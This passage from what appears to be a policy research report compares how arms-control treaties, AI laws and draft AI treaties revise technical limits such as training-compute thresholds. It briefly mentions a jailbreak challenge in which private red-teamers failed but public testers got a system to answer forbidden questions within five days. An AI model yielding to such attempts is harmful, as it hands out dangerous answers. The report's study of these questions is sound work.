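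That would leave the commission with matters such as report formats, inspection schedules and approved measuring equipment. But governments can choose a different test. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows changes to its schedules through a simplified procedure, even though a new entry creates new duties, and the Montreal Protocol allows binding changes to its limits. An AI treaty could expressly let a commission change the ceiling, but if it copied New START's wording, every such change would need ratification.

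### When the meetings stopped

The two countries paused inspections in 2020, early in the pandemic, and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia excluded its sites from inspection under a Protocol provision for exceptional cases. It complained that Western flight bans and visa rules kept its own inspectors from reaching American sites. It also refused to convene the commission within the required time. On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty, and linked the decision to Western support for Ukraine.

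The United States called the suspension legally invalid and took countermeasures. It stopped sending Russia the twice-yearly data and most notifications, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

The exchange of telemetry, the data that missiles transmit during test flights, ended for a different reason. The two countries had to agree in the commission each year on how many launches to share data from, and they could not set that number without meeting. The US State Department noted that the treaty did not require the United States to provide data unilaterally. Russia's refusal to meet therefore stopped a routine exchange as well as further changes to the Protocol.

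The ceilings lasted longer because they did not depend on new decisions. Both countries said they would keep observing them, although neither could fully check the other without inspections. But the treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments had used in February 2021, two days before the original expiry date.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. On 6 February 2026, the day after the treaty expired, the American delegation told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the limits were "no longer relevant". It said that one nuclear power, evidently China, was rapidly expanding its arsenal and that another had many weapons the treaty did not cover.

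The United States and Russia reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months, according to the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026). Six months after the treaty expired, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were having no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). The American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from a Russian state outlet. This statement of intent does not replace the treaty's ceilings.

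### The IAEA's power to change its lists

The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. After inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that adopts a protocol based on this model gives the agency more information and access than its basic safeguards agreement requires. Annex I lists 15 activities that the country must declare, such as assembling the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Annex II lists equipment and materials whose export the country must report every three months.

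Article 16 lets the Board amend both lists "upon the advice of an open-ended working group of experts". Amendments take effect four months later. Goodman and Stern (2023) explain in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* that "open-ended" means any IAEA member can send an expert. Mayhew (2023) writes in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* that a change would automatically apply to every country's additional protocol. Article 16 doesn't require ratification or provide for an objection period or opt-out, and the four-month wait is shorter than the six months for a Montreal Protocol adjustment.

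This was a lot of power to give a board of 35 countries. By contrast, under the agency's older standard agreement, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), if the Board adds a substance to the definition of nuclear material, the addition binds a country only once that country accepts it. In 1996 negotiators considered requiring each country, or the IAEA's General Conference, to approve changes to the new annexes, but some thought this would be too cumbersome. Belgium proposed the expert group as a compromise that gave countries outside the Board a say without giving each of them a veto.

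### Why nobody has used it

Nobody had made a formal proposal under Article 16 by 2023, according to Goodman and Stern, and there is no sign that anyone has since. As a result, the annexes are out of date. Annex II came from the mid-1990s version of the Trigger List, an export-control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group that had reached its fourteenth revision by 2019. *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023), a summary of an expert panel, lists ten additions since 1997, including special valves for enrichment plants.

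Mayhew cites, as an example, an entry on reactor coolant pumps that refers to an American engineering standard that has since changed. Experts might also want to remove entries such as nuclear-grade graphite, which is now much easier to obtain. Tritium, a component of some nuclear weapons, is missing from Annex I because the original negotiators could not agree on it. Their chair proposed adopting the items that had consensus and noted that the Board could amend the list later.

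The IAEA Board can revise the annexes by majority but never has. The voting rule doesn't explain this, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus and has revised its list many times. The suppliers mostly share an interest in controlling nuclear exports, while the Board also includes developing countries that are wary of new reporting duties.

The Board came closest to a review in 2005, when it set up an advisory committee on safeguards at the United States' suggestion. The IAEA's secretariat asked the committee to consider whether the annexes needed amending. The committee met twelve times without agreeing on any recommendations. Mayhew (2023), in *Proactive or Reactive*, blames a vague mandate and political tensions, including frustration over slow nuclear disarmament and the American invasion of Iraq. Developing countries resisted any proposal that seemed to add to their obligations.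 Some members also blocked the creation of working groups, where specialists could have discussed the technical questions separately.

The 2023 panel found other obstacles. The secretariat and the member states would each prefer the other to act first, and some governments may fear having to change their national laws. That fear is understandable, because an amendment would bind them in four months with no way to opt out. A government that does not want an amendment is therefore safest keeping the process from starting.

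Waiting has made the problem worse, because the first update would now have to cover more than 25 years of changes. Goodman and Stern write that countries have come to see the supposedly simplified process as a significant hurdle. The Montreal Protocol requires an expert assessment at least every four years, but Article 16 has no such schedule. Mayhew recommends regular reviews, partly so that using the power does not become a political act in itself.

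The panel suggested starting with informal talks among a few countries that have the technology, then widening them, and setting up the formal expert group only near the end. This is probably the best way to get an amendment through, but the talks could easily take longer than the four months that Article 16 sets.

### Consent between rivals

Two-party consent suits rivals because neither will let other countries decide how many weapons it can keep or what foreign inspectors can see. A draft AI agreement gives the United States and China vetoes for similar reasons. A government can join more easily when it knows it cannot be outvoted. Once both sides agree, they follow the same text from the same day.

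New START's record partly supports this. All three technical changes under Article XV came after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, when relations were already poor. Neither country had much to gain from blocking a better list of radiation detectors.

But the arrangement had no fallback once Russia refused to meet. Majority voting would not have solved this, since two parties cannot form a majority without agreeing, and a state willing to suspend a treaty would probably ignore a decision it had opposed. A default rule that carried over the previous year's number of telemetry exchanges until both sides changed it might have helped a little, because Russia's absence would not then have ended the obligation.

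A default that keeps the old number is less useful for an AI limit. A nuclear warhead from 2010 was about as destructive in 2026, so the ceilings remained about as strict even after years without a meeting. Over the same period, improvements in training methods would have made a compute ceiling less strict, and either country could have blocked a correction by not attending meetings.

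## How AI laws and draft AI treaties provide for revising thresholds

Laws in the European Union, California and New York use training compute thresholds to identify the most powerful AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the EU's threshold without a new law, while changing the thresholds in California and New York requires an act of the legislature. None of the three thresholds seems to have changed as of December 2026. Three draft treaties propose much lower limits, and two of them would let a single official change those limits almost immediately. All three drafts are somewhat unclear about who could make a lasting change.

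### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They have to test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. *Article 51* puts a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

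Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 adds a presumption that a model has high impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP in total to train it. The developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model equally capable. The threshold therefore mainly determines which developers have to notify the Commission, so an error in it does less harm than an error in the threshold for an outright ban.

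The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, the instrument it also used to add quantum computers to the EU's export list. It must notify the European Parliament and the Council once it adopts the new figure. According to the copy of the AI Act on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, either institution then has three months to object, which it can extend by another three. The delegated act can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission they will not object. An objection requires a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so no single country can block a change. Once in force, the new threshold binds developers throughout the EU without national legislation.

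Under *Article 97*, the European Commission's power to do this is also renewed by default. It lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then for another five, unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the first period ends.

The procedure's weak point is how it starts. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold, but only "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, and sets no date for a review. Nobody else can propose a new figure, so a government that thinks the threshold is out of date can only lobby the Commission.

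Article 51 also gives two reasons for changing the threshold. Better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same computation, which is a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware makes computation cheaper, so more developers pass 10^25 with models that are no longer among the best, which is a reason to raise it. The definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the threshold, because it compares each model with the most advanced current ones. A model as good as the best of 2023 is no longer among them, though it is still as risky, or nearly as risky, as it was then.

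The threshold has covered more models over time. In a footnote to its *Summary* of a draft treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4, in 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, presumably upwards, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

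An internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026 and gave less priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That order is understandable, since a number is easier to revise than a description of dangerous abilities. But when the EU amended other parts of the act in July 2026, Article 51 still had the original threshold of 10^25, and there is no sign of a change since.

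### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on it. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

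California's SB 53 does not let any agency change the compute threshold. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the legislature should update the definitions, including that of a frontier model, but the legislature does not have to follow the advice. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

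New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The legislature amended the act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law but kept the threshold. Under the act, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees developers. An agency can normally fill in the details of a statute but cannot rewrite its definitions, so a new threshold would probably need another act.

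Neither state seems to have changed its threshold by December 2026, which is unsurprising because the laws are new and California's first official recommendation is not due until January 2027. A legislature can act quickly when it wants to, but it has to find time for a bill. Canada's three attempts to update its list of chemical weapons show how long that can take even when nobody objects.

### Capable models below the threshold

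The American threshold may already be too high. Many models near the frontier in 2025 used far less computation, according to MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its examples are the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. Both are also below the EU's threshold.

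If a company trained its best model with 6 × 10^25 operations, the model would be at six times the EU threshold, and the company would have to notify the Commission and meet the duties for systemic risk. In California the same model would fall below the 10^26 threshold for frontier models, so the company could release it without the report that SB 53 requires. The company's wider duties may still apply if it has trained another model above 10^26, but the law would then cover that model and not the company's best one.

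DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B were near the frontier rather than at it, so they do not show that California's law misses the leading models. But the models below its threshold will become more capable, because developers get more out of the same computation each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates this gain at about sixfold a year.

The EU is better protected against this because its threshold is lower and the Commission can designate a model regardless of compute. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 to regulate fewer models, it would have to find any highly capable models below the new threshold and designate them one by one. Outsiders could not easily check its choice of threshold, since public data allow confident estimates of training compute for only some models, according to Scher and colleagues.

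### Three draft treaties

The draft treaties would set limits at or below a hundredth of the American threshold. They would ban training above those limits, whereas the laws mostly require testing and reports, so an outdated number would matter far more in a treaty. The longest draft is by Scher and colleagues of MIRI's technical governance team. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains a similar draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The oldest and shortest draft is in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023).

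| | MIRI's agreement | The book's treaty | Miotti's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training runs | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Ban on further training of existing models | Above 10^23 FLOP | Above 10^23 FLOP | None |
| Monitoring or regulation | Above 10^22 FLOP | Above 10^22 FLOP | Above 10^21 FLOP |
| Who changes the limits | A technical body, with a veto for the United States and China | A secretariat, with a majority of a 15-member council | An agency that does not exist yet |
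| Emergency changes | Immediate, for 30 days | Immediate, for 30 days | None |
| Amending the main articles | Agreement of the United States and China | Acceptance by every party, or no rejection within 90 days | No clause |
| Review conference | Every three years | Every three years | At least once a year |

The limits are strict by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the threshold for the ban. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 partly to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they describe their numbers as guesses that need further study. They would prefer a limit based on a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

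### Thirty days in MIRI's agreement

In MIRI's draft agreement, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, decides by consensus. The Director-General of a technical body under the Council can change the compute limits immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless both governments approve it.

No treaty in force has a procedure this fast for a limit this important. New START's commission could act in a day, but it could not change the treaty's limits. Under this procedure, the Director-General acts first and the governments decide afterwards. The technical body can also test models trained within the limits, so the Director-General would have some evidence to act on.

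If either government refuses to approve the change, the old limit presumably returns on the thirty-first day. The agreement has no rule on what happens next. The Director-General might reissue the order for another thirty days, which would make a temporary power permanent, and the text does not clearly allow or forbid this. It also has no rule for a developer that had to stop a training run during the thirty days and now wants to restart it.

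An emergency change might not last the full thirty days. Another clause gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, and an emergency order appears to be one. On that reading, China or the United States could cancel the change the day it was issued. MIRI's *Summary* describes emergency changes as lasting "up to thirty days", which is consistent with this reading but doesn't confirm it. The drafters could prevent early cancellation by stating that the veto does not apply until the thirty days are over.

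If the Director-General lowered the ban's threshold to 10^23 FLOP and the United States let the change lapse, a data centre with 1,600 of Nvidia's H100 chips could still finish a run at the old limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a week. This follows from Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s would need two years.

But any run above 10^22 FLOP also needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either can refuse. If China wanted the stricter limit and the United States did not, China's inspector could turn down every run above 10^23. Either government can therefore impose a lower ban in practice, even though it cannot get one adopted. This power probably matters more than the emergency clause, and it makes the agreement much less likely to get stuck with a lax limit than its voting rule suggests. Inspectors cannot lower the 10^22 limit itself this way, because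 runs below it need no approval. If an emergency change lowered that limit and then lapsed, inspectors could no longer refuse runs between the lowered limit and 10^22.

The ordinary procedure for changing thresholds is less clear. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes to technical definitions, while Article XIV lets it "change" them, subject to the Council's veto. If it can only propose, a change needs both governments' agreement, so either can block it by not responding. If it can change the definitions itself, its decision stands until one of them objects. MIRI's *Summary* supports the second reading. The veto has no deadline, however, so a government could let a lower limit stand for a year and then cancel it.

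The Council can amend the main articles by consensus, and the amendment then takes effect for all parties. Parties outside the Council receive the text with an explanation and may send recommendations, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. Two governments could therefore change the agreement's central commitments without the consent of another party, such as the Netherlands or Japan. The Montreal Protocol can also bind a party that disagrees, but that party gets a vote, and the procedure applies only to timetables.

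Leaving would also be hard, because a state must give twelve months' notice and, before it leaves, hand over or disable its larger clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues argue that limiting the number of governments that must agree to a change keeps the agreement flexible. They leave room to add other powerful states to the Council, though each addition would bring another veto.

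### Majority and unanimity in the book's treaty

The book's treaty shares much of its wording with MIRI's agreement, including the thirty-day emergency power, but it gives the decision to a larger body. Its Executive Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and none has a veto. When the Director-General asks it to keep an emergency change, the Council tries for consensus. If it has not reached consensus after 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides.

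This makes a lapse less likely, since neither the United States nor China could cause one alone. But the Council can meet with ten members, two thirds of the total, so six votes would be enough to change the global limit on AI training. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, could both be outvoted. They would be unlikely to accept that, and MIRI's agreement, published in November 2025, about two months after the book, gives each of them a veto.

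The Council's attendance rule also lets a minority block a change. If six of the fifteen members stay away, the remaining nine cannot vote, and an emergency change would presumably expire after thirty days. Russia stopped New START's commission by refusing to meet, but under this treaty it would need five other members to stay away too.

The voting rules are also odd. The Council needs a two-thirds majority to allow a particular exception, such as a large training run for a medical system, but only a simple majority to raise the limit for every kind of model, provided that the secretariat proposes it. The drafters probably did not intend this, since an exception for one medical system is surely less dangerous than a higher limit for everyone.

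Putting the numbers in the treaty's main articles creates a further difficulty. The book's *Article XIV* treats any revision of those articles as an amendment, which is subject to much stricter rules, but Article IV expressly lets the secretariat modify the compute limits. The specific power would probably prevail over the general rule, though a state that disliked a new limit would certainly argue the opposite. According to the annotations to the draft, the numbers are in the main text for clarity, and a real treaty might put such details elsewhere. Moving them to an annex would require another correction, because the treaty gives the power to revise annexes to a conference of all the parties, acting on the Council's recommendation.

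The rules for amendments contradict each other. At least a third of the parties must support considering a proposal. One paragraph then requires every party to accept it. The next treats a change as approved if the Council recommends it and no party rejects it within 90 days, an objection period borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Suppose the treaty has 100 parties and the Council recommends an amendment, which 60 parties accept in writing while the other 40 never reply. The amendment would fail under the first paragraph but pass under the second.

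The drafters may have meant the 90-day rule only for technical changes, which is how the Chemical Weapons Convention uses it. As written, it could also apply to changes to the treaty's purposes, so a government could accept a new basic obligation by not responding within 90 days. The draft also omits that convention's next step, in which a conference can overrule an objection by vote, so a single rejection would block an amendment.

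This draft also treats silence as approval at a lower level. A developer that wants to train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP has to report its plan, and the plan is approved if the new agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes, so a plan would be approved by default only if the agency missed the deadline. An agency in its first year, with thousands of reports and few staff, could well do so. MIRI's agreement requires written approval for the same runs.

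### Miotti's yearly conference

Under Miotti's draft treaty, states would ban models above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP. In Article III, the parties recognise that dangerous AI will need less computation over time, and agree to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. Article X adds a yearly conference to discuss both thresholds.

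But the conference has no power to act on its conclusions. The treaty has no voting rule for it and no amendment clause. Under Article VI, an international agency would be responsible for adjusting both thresholds, but the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create one, and such negotiations can last decades.

Until they succeeded, the default rules of the Vienna Convention would presumably apply. Lowering the threshold would then require an ordinary amendment, which would bind only the states that accepted it. Delegates could agree every year that 10^24 was too high without changing the limit. An earlier posting of the text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, invited others to strengthen the treaty and describe its limits in more detail. The later version has the same thresholds and revision clause.

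Once it existed, the agency could lift the moratorium if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level and superintelligent AI safely. The draft also makes the agency responsible for researching how to control such systems, so it would be judging its own work, and the parties would have no vote on the result. A simple remedy would be to require the conference to approve any increase in the threshold.

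A more basic defect is that Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, while developers do most large training runs with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Under a literal reading, much of a modern training run would not count. No clause provides for changing the definition, so the parties could lower the threshold every year and still miss the largest models. The two other drafts avoid this by counting the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Their technical bodies can also revise definitions, so they could adjust the unit and the limit together, as the Wassenaar Arrangement did for computers in 2005.

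### When to raise a limit, and who decides

The drafts concentrate on tightening limits, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when states should loosen them. Finke assumes a cap on training compute agreed by China and the members of NATO, and imagines raising it in steps as the world becomes better prepared. Finke looked at earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, including START, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and found none that specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly provide for individual states to withdraw before then.

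Finke grades conditions for lifting a limit on AI by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether earlier treaties have used them. The simplest conditions do badly on accuracy. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer, and developers can spend the last year preparing a huge training run. A period without serious AI accidents would be better evidence of safety, but only for the models that the limit already allows. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident on purpose.

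Progress in safety research gets the best grade for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke gives the example of a system that testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to trick into giving harmful answers. No tester succeeded on all ten forbidden questions, but when the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. A treaty that had used the private test as its condition for raising the limit would have raised it too soon.

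Finke would postpone setting the conditions for relaxing the cap, because nobody can yet write good ones. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. These would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would then have to agree to the conditions. If they failed to agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

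This division of labour is sensible because the experts would have time to see how the limits worked, and the states would keep the final decision, as the Montreal Protocol's parties do when they set timetables after reading their panels' reports. It also avoids the conflict of interest in Miotti's agency, as long as the organisation does not build advanced AI itself. Finke recognises that requiring all parties to agree may be too demanding, and suggests that a chosen group of them could decide instead.

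The main risk is what happens if the parties do not agree. Finke's agreement ends after five years unless the parties act, so a state that wanted to remove the limit could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait. New START ended on its expiry date in much the same way. MIRI's agreement has no expiry date, so the limit would stay in place if the governments could not agree on a new one. That default is safer for a state that fears superintelligence, but a state that expects large benefits from AI might refuse to join an agreement that could bind it for decades.

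Finke's response to such a state includes a right to withdraw on only four months' notice after extraordinary events. The figure is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, which took about four months. A longer notice period could let a country outside the agreement catch up before a party was free to respond. Miotti would require six months' notice and MIRI twelve. A short notice period may persuade more governments to join, but it also lets a party that loses an argument over the threshold leave before the next yearly conference.

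## What the procedures have in common and where they differ

Simplified procedures save time mainly after a treaty body has adopted a change, because governments no longer have to ratify it one by one. They do much less to speed up the negotiations beforehand, and nothing to make a government propose a change. The procedures differ most in whether a state that objects can stop the change for everyone, exempt only itself, or do neither.

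### The procedures side by side

The table leaves out the 1974 convention on ship safety, whose rules are close to MARPOL's. The last row shows the 1960 rules, which required explicit acceptance.

| Procedure | Who adopts, and by what majority | What silence means | Who can block | Does it bind an objector? | Time from proposal to legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons schedules | All parties if none objects, otherwise two thirds of those voting at the conference | Approval of the Council's recommendation | More than a third of those voting at the conference | Yes | About 360 days without an objection, 600 for the first Novichok entries |
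| MARPOL annexes | Committee, two thirds of parties voting | Acceptance | More than a third at the vote, then a third of parties or half the world's tonnage | Not if it opts out | At least 22 months, 16 of them after adoption |
| CITES Appendices I and II | Conference, two thirds of parties voting | Acceptance | More than a third at the vote | Not if it enters a reservation | 251 days in 2025–26, 90 of them after adoption |
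| Wassenaar lists | All members, by consensus | Agreement | Any member | An objection stops the change | About nine months to agree on metal powders, then 345 days to enter EU law |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Meeting of the parties, by consensus or a double majority | Nothing, since the change binds anyway | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | Yes | A little over a year |
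| New START technical changes | Both governments | Refusal | Either government | An objection stops the change | In force on the day of signature |
| IAEA protocol annexes | Board of Governors, by majority | Nothing, since the change binds anyway | Half of the Board members voting | Yes | Four months after adoption, never used |
| EU compute threshold | European Commission | Approval by Parliament and Council | A majority of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments | Yes | Normally three to six months after adoption, not yet used |
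| Emergency change in MIRI's draft AI agreement | Director-General | The change lapses after 30 days | The United States or China | Yes, while it lasts | Immediate |
| Ship safety convention, 1960 rules | Assembly, two thirds, then acceptance by two thirds of parties | Refusal, until two thirds accept | Just over a third of parties, by doing nothing | No, but it could lose its place in the convention | No amendment took effect |

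A state that dislikes a change can usually block it or opt out of it. An outvoted state can do neither under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol or the IAEA's Additional Protocol. These treaties give majorities the most power on paper, but governments have used it cautiously. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention approved the Novichok entries by consensus, the parties to the Montreal Protocol have apparently never voted on an adjustment, and the IAEA's Board has never changed the Additional Protocol's lists. The three treaties show how states reach consensus when they know that a vote could follow, but none offers a clear case of a majority forcing a change on a state that then had to carry it out.

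### What a silence rule speeds up

The best evidence that treating silence as acceptance saves time comes from ship safety, where the rule changed but the organisation and the subject stayed the same. Seven sets of amendments never took effect under explicit acceptance, but under tacit acceptance amendments usually take effect within two years. All the time saved came after adoption, because adopting an amendment took a two-thirds vote under both rules.

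Tacit acceptance is slower than the other simplified procedures. A CITES listing takes effect 90 days after the conference, a change to the IAEA's lists would take four months, and the two Montreal adjustments with known dates took between seven and nine months. Tacit acceptance under MARPOL takes 16 months, ten of them for objections. MARPOL's drafters accepted the longer wait to give governments a last chance to refuse. A treaty without an objection period can be quicker, if states are willing to join it.

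The no-objection procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention saves time at an earlier stage, because the parties do not have to wait for their yearly conference to approve a change. This advantage is easily lost, since a single letter from Russia added about 240 days.

Neither kind of silence rule shortens negotiations. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, governments took about three years to adopt the double-hull rules, which took effect 16 months later. The emissions charge has already gone more than 16 months without being adopted.

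The longest delays come before anyone makes a proposal. Novichok agents stayed off the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules for about ten years after a chemist from the Soviet programme discussed them in a book, and the IAEA's lists date from 1997. A fixed date for review, like the Montreal Protocol's assessment every four years, does more to shorten this delay than any rule on how states respond to a proposal.

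### Whether opt-outs make agreement easier

The usual argument for opt-outs is that a government will accept majority voting more readily if it can exempt itself after losing a vote. The most relevant numbers come from Jean Galbraith's *Treaty Options* (2013), which studied how the framing of optional commitments affects whether states take them on.

One of her tests concerned the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. Many treaties let one party take another to this court over the treaty's meaning or application. Some apply this rule by default and don't mention exemptions, though a state can still make a reservation. Others apply it by default but expressly let states opt out, and a third group applies it only to states that opt in. Under all three, a state can avoid the court by making at most a short declaration, so the wording should make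 little difference if governments cared only about the result.

*Behavioral International Law and Economics* (van Aaken, 2014) summarizes the study. When parties had to opt in to the court's jurisdiction, an average of 5% did. When they had an express right to opt out, 80% kept the court's jurisdiction, and when the right to make a reservation was only implied, 95% did. So even mentioning the right to opt out seems to matter. The UN climate convention has an opt-in clause, which only the Netherlands had used when *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations* (Hyvarinen) discussed the findings.

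Galbraith found a similar effect in human rights treaties. States joined optional protocols, which are separate documents, much more often than they accepted equivalent opt-in clauses inside the main treaty. She attributes the difference to biases that officials, or the voters they answer to, share with other people. People tend to stay with whatever is already in place, and they notice a separate document more than a clause in a long one. Teichman and Zamir, in *Normative Aspects of Nudging in the International Sphere*, call such a default "sticky".

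This is good evidence that few states will opt out of a change that binds them by default, but weaker evidence that opt-outs make agreement easier. The percentages describe states that had already joined a treaty, so they don't show how many joined because it allowed opt-outs. A strong default could even discourage some governments from joining. Van Aaken's later essay, *Behavioral Sciences and International Law*, notes that the choice between opting in and opting out may affect states' willingness to commit.

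The comparison is also limited because negotiators chose the wording of each clause, and they may have used opt-in clauses where they expected resistance. Some of the gap between 5% and 80% probably reflects differences between the treaties, though it would be surprising if all of it did.

The figures are even weaker evidence about limits on weapons or other security matters. Accepting the court's jurisdiction has no practical effect on a government until another state sues, and states have brought cases under only a few of the almost 300 treaties that mention the court. A limit on weapons affects what a government can do every day, so officials are much less likely to leave the default in place through inattention.

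Governments seem to be more careful about military matters. States can also accept the court's jurisdiction over legal disputes in general, and by late 2019, 74 had done so, though 16 of them excluded disputes about armed conflict or military affairs. Only three of the nine nuclear-armed states had accepted it. India and Pakistan excluded matters of national security, and Britain in effect excluded disputes about nuclear weapons.

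The treaties in the table offer some indirect evidence about which procedures states will agree to. More than half of the annex procedures in the survey of environmental treaties combine a majority vote with an opt-out, which suggests that negotiators can easily get states to accept this combination. But an opt-out helps only if it protects a state from what it fears, which is probably why the United States fought the shipping charge instead of accepting an exemption.

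### The American rejection of the 2024 health amendments

Opt-outs are harmless if the rule doesn't depend much on the states that use them. A recent test is the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's (WHO) binding rules on how countries detect, report and respond to disease outbreaks. The WHO's assembly adopts amendments, which bind every party that does not reject them in time. In 2022 the assembly shortened the period for rejection from 18 months to 10, and the wait before amendments take effect from 24 months to 12, both counted from the date the WHO notifies the parties.

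On 1 June 2024 the assembly adopted a large set of amendments by consensus, after about two years of negotiation. They created a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency", according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). They also set up a committee to oversee how countries carry out the rules and a mechanism to help pay for that work.

President Trump's administration began withdrawing the United States from the WHO as soon as it took office in January 2025. But the State Department said the amendments would still have bound the country, according to The Standard's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms*. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. A press release from the Department of Health and Human Services, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations*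 (2025), claimed that the amendments would let the WHO order global lockdowns. That is wrong, because the regulations define the WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice.

Italy rejected the amendments too, according to 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*. So did Israel, according to *U.S. Rejects International Health Regulations Championed by Biden, With Italy and Israel* by C-Fam, an American advocacy group that welcomed the decision. The amendments took effect for most other parties on 19 September 2025, 475 days after adoption. A few states had rejected the shorter periods in 2022, so the earlier, longer periods still applied to them.

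The opt-out worked well in one respect, because a government that had already decided to leave the organisation could not delay the amendments for everyone else. Although the United States rejected the amendments, it was still bound by the earlier version of the regulations, which already required it to report serious outbreaks.

But exemptions work badly for infectious disease, because an outbreak in one country can reach the others however well they prepare. The new funding mechanism also has less money if a rich country stays out. The damage may go unnoticed for years, until a pandemic in which governments need to act on the same alert and some have never accepted it.

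The other opt-outs also varied in how much harm they did. The American opt-out on double hulls did little harm, while the reservations on fin whales exempt trade between Iceland and Japan from the ban.

The number of states that opt out can be a misleading guide to how much an amendment covers. Suppose 98 of 100 parties accept a lower limit on a chemical, but the other two make 70% of it. The new limit then covers only 30% of production. Other countries can narrow this gap if they can apply the rule to the objectors' trade, as ports do with foreign ships, but this works only when something crosses a border.

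### Is agreeing to the procedure enough?

Lawyers disagree about whether a state has consented to a change that took effect because the state said nothing or was outvoted. The simplest defence of these procedures is that the state consented to them when it joined the treaty.

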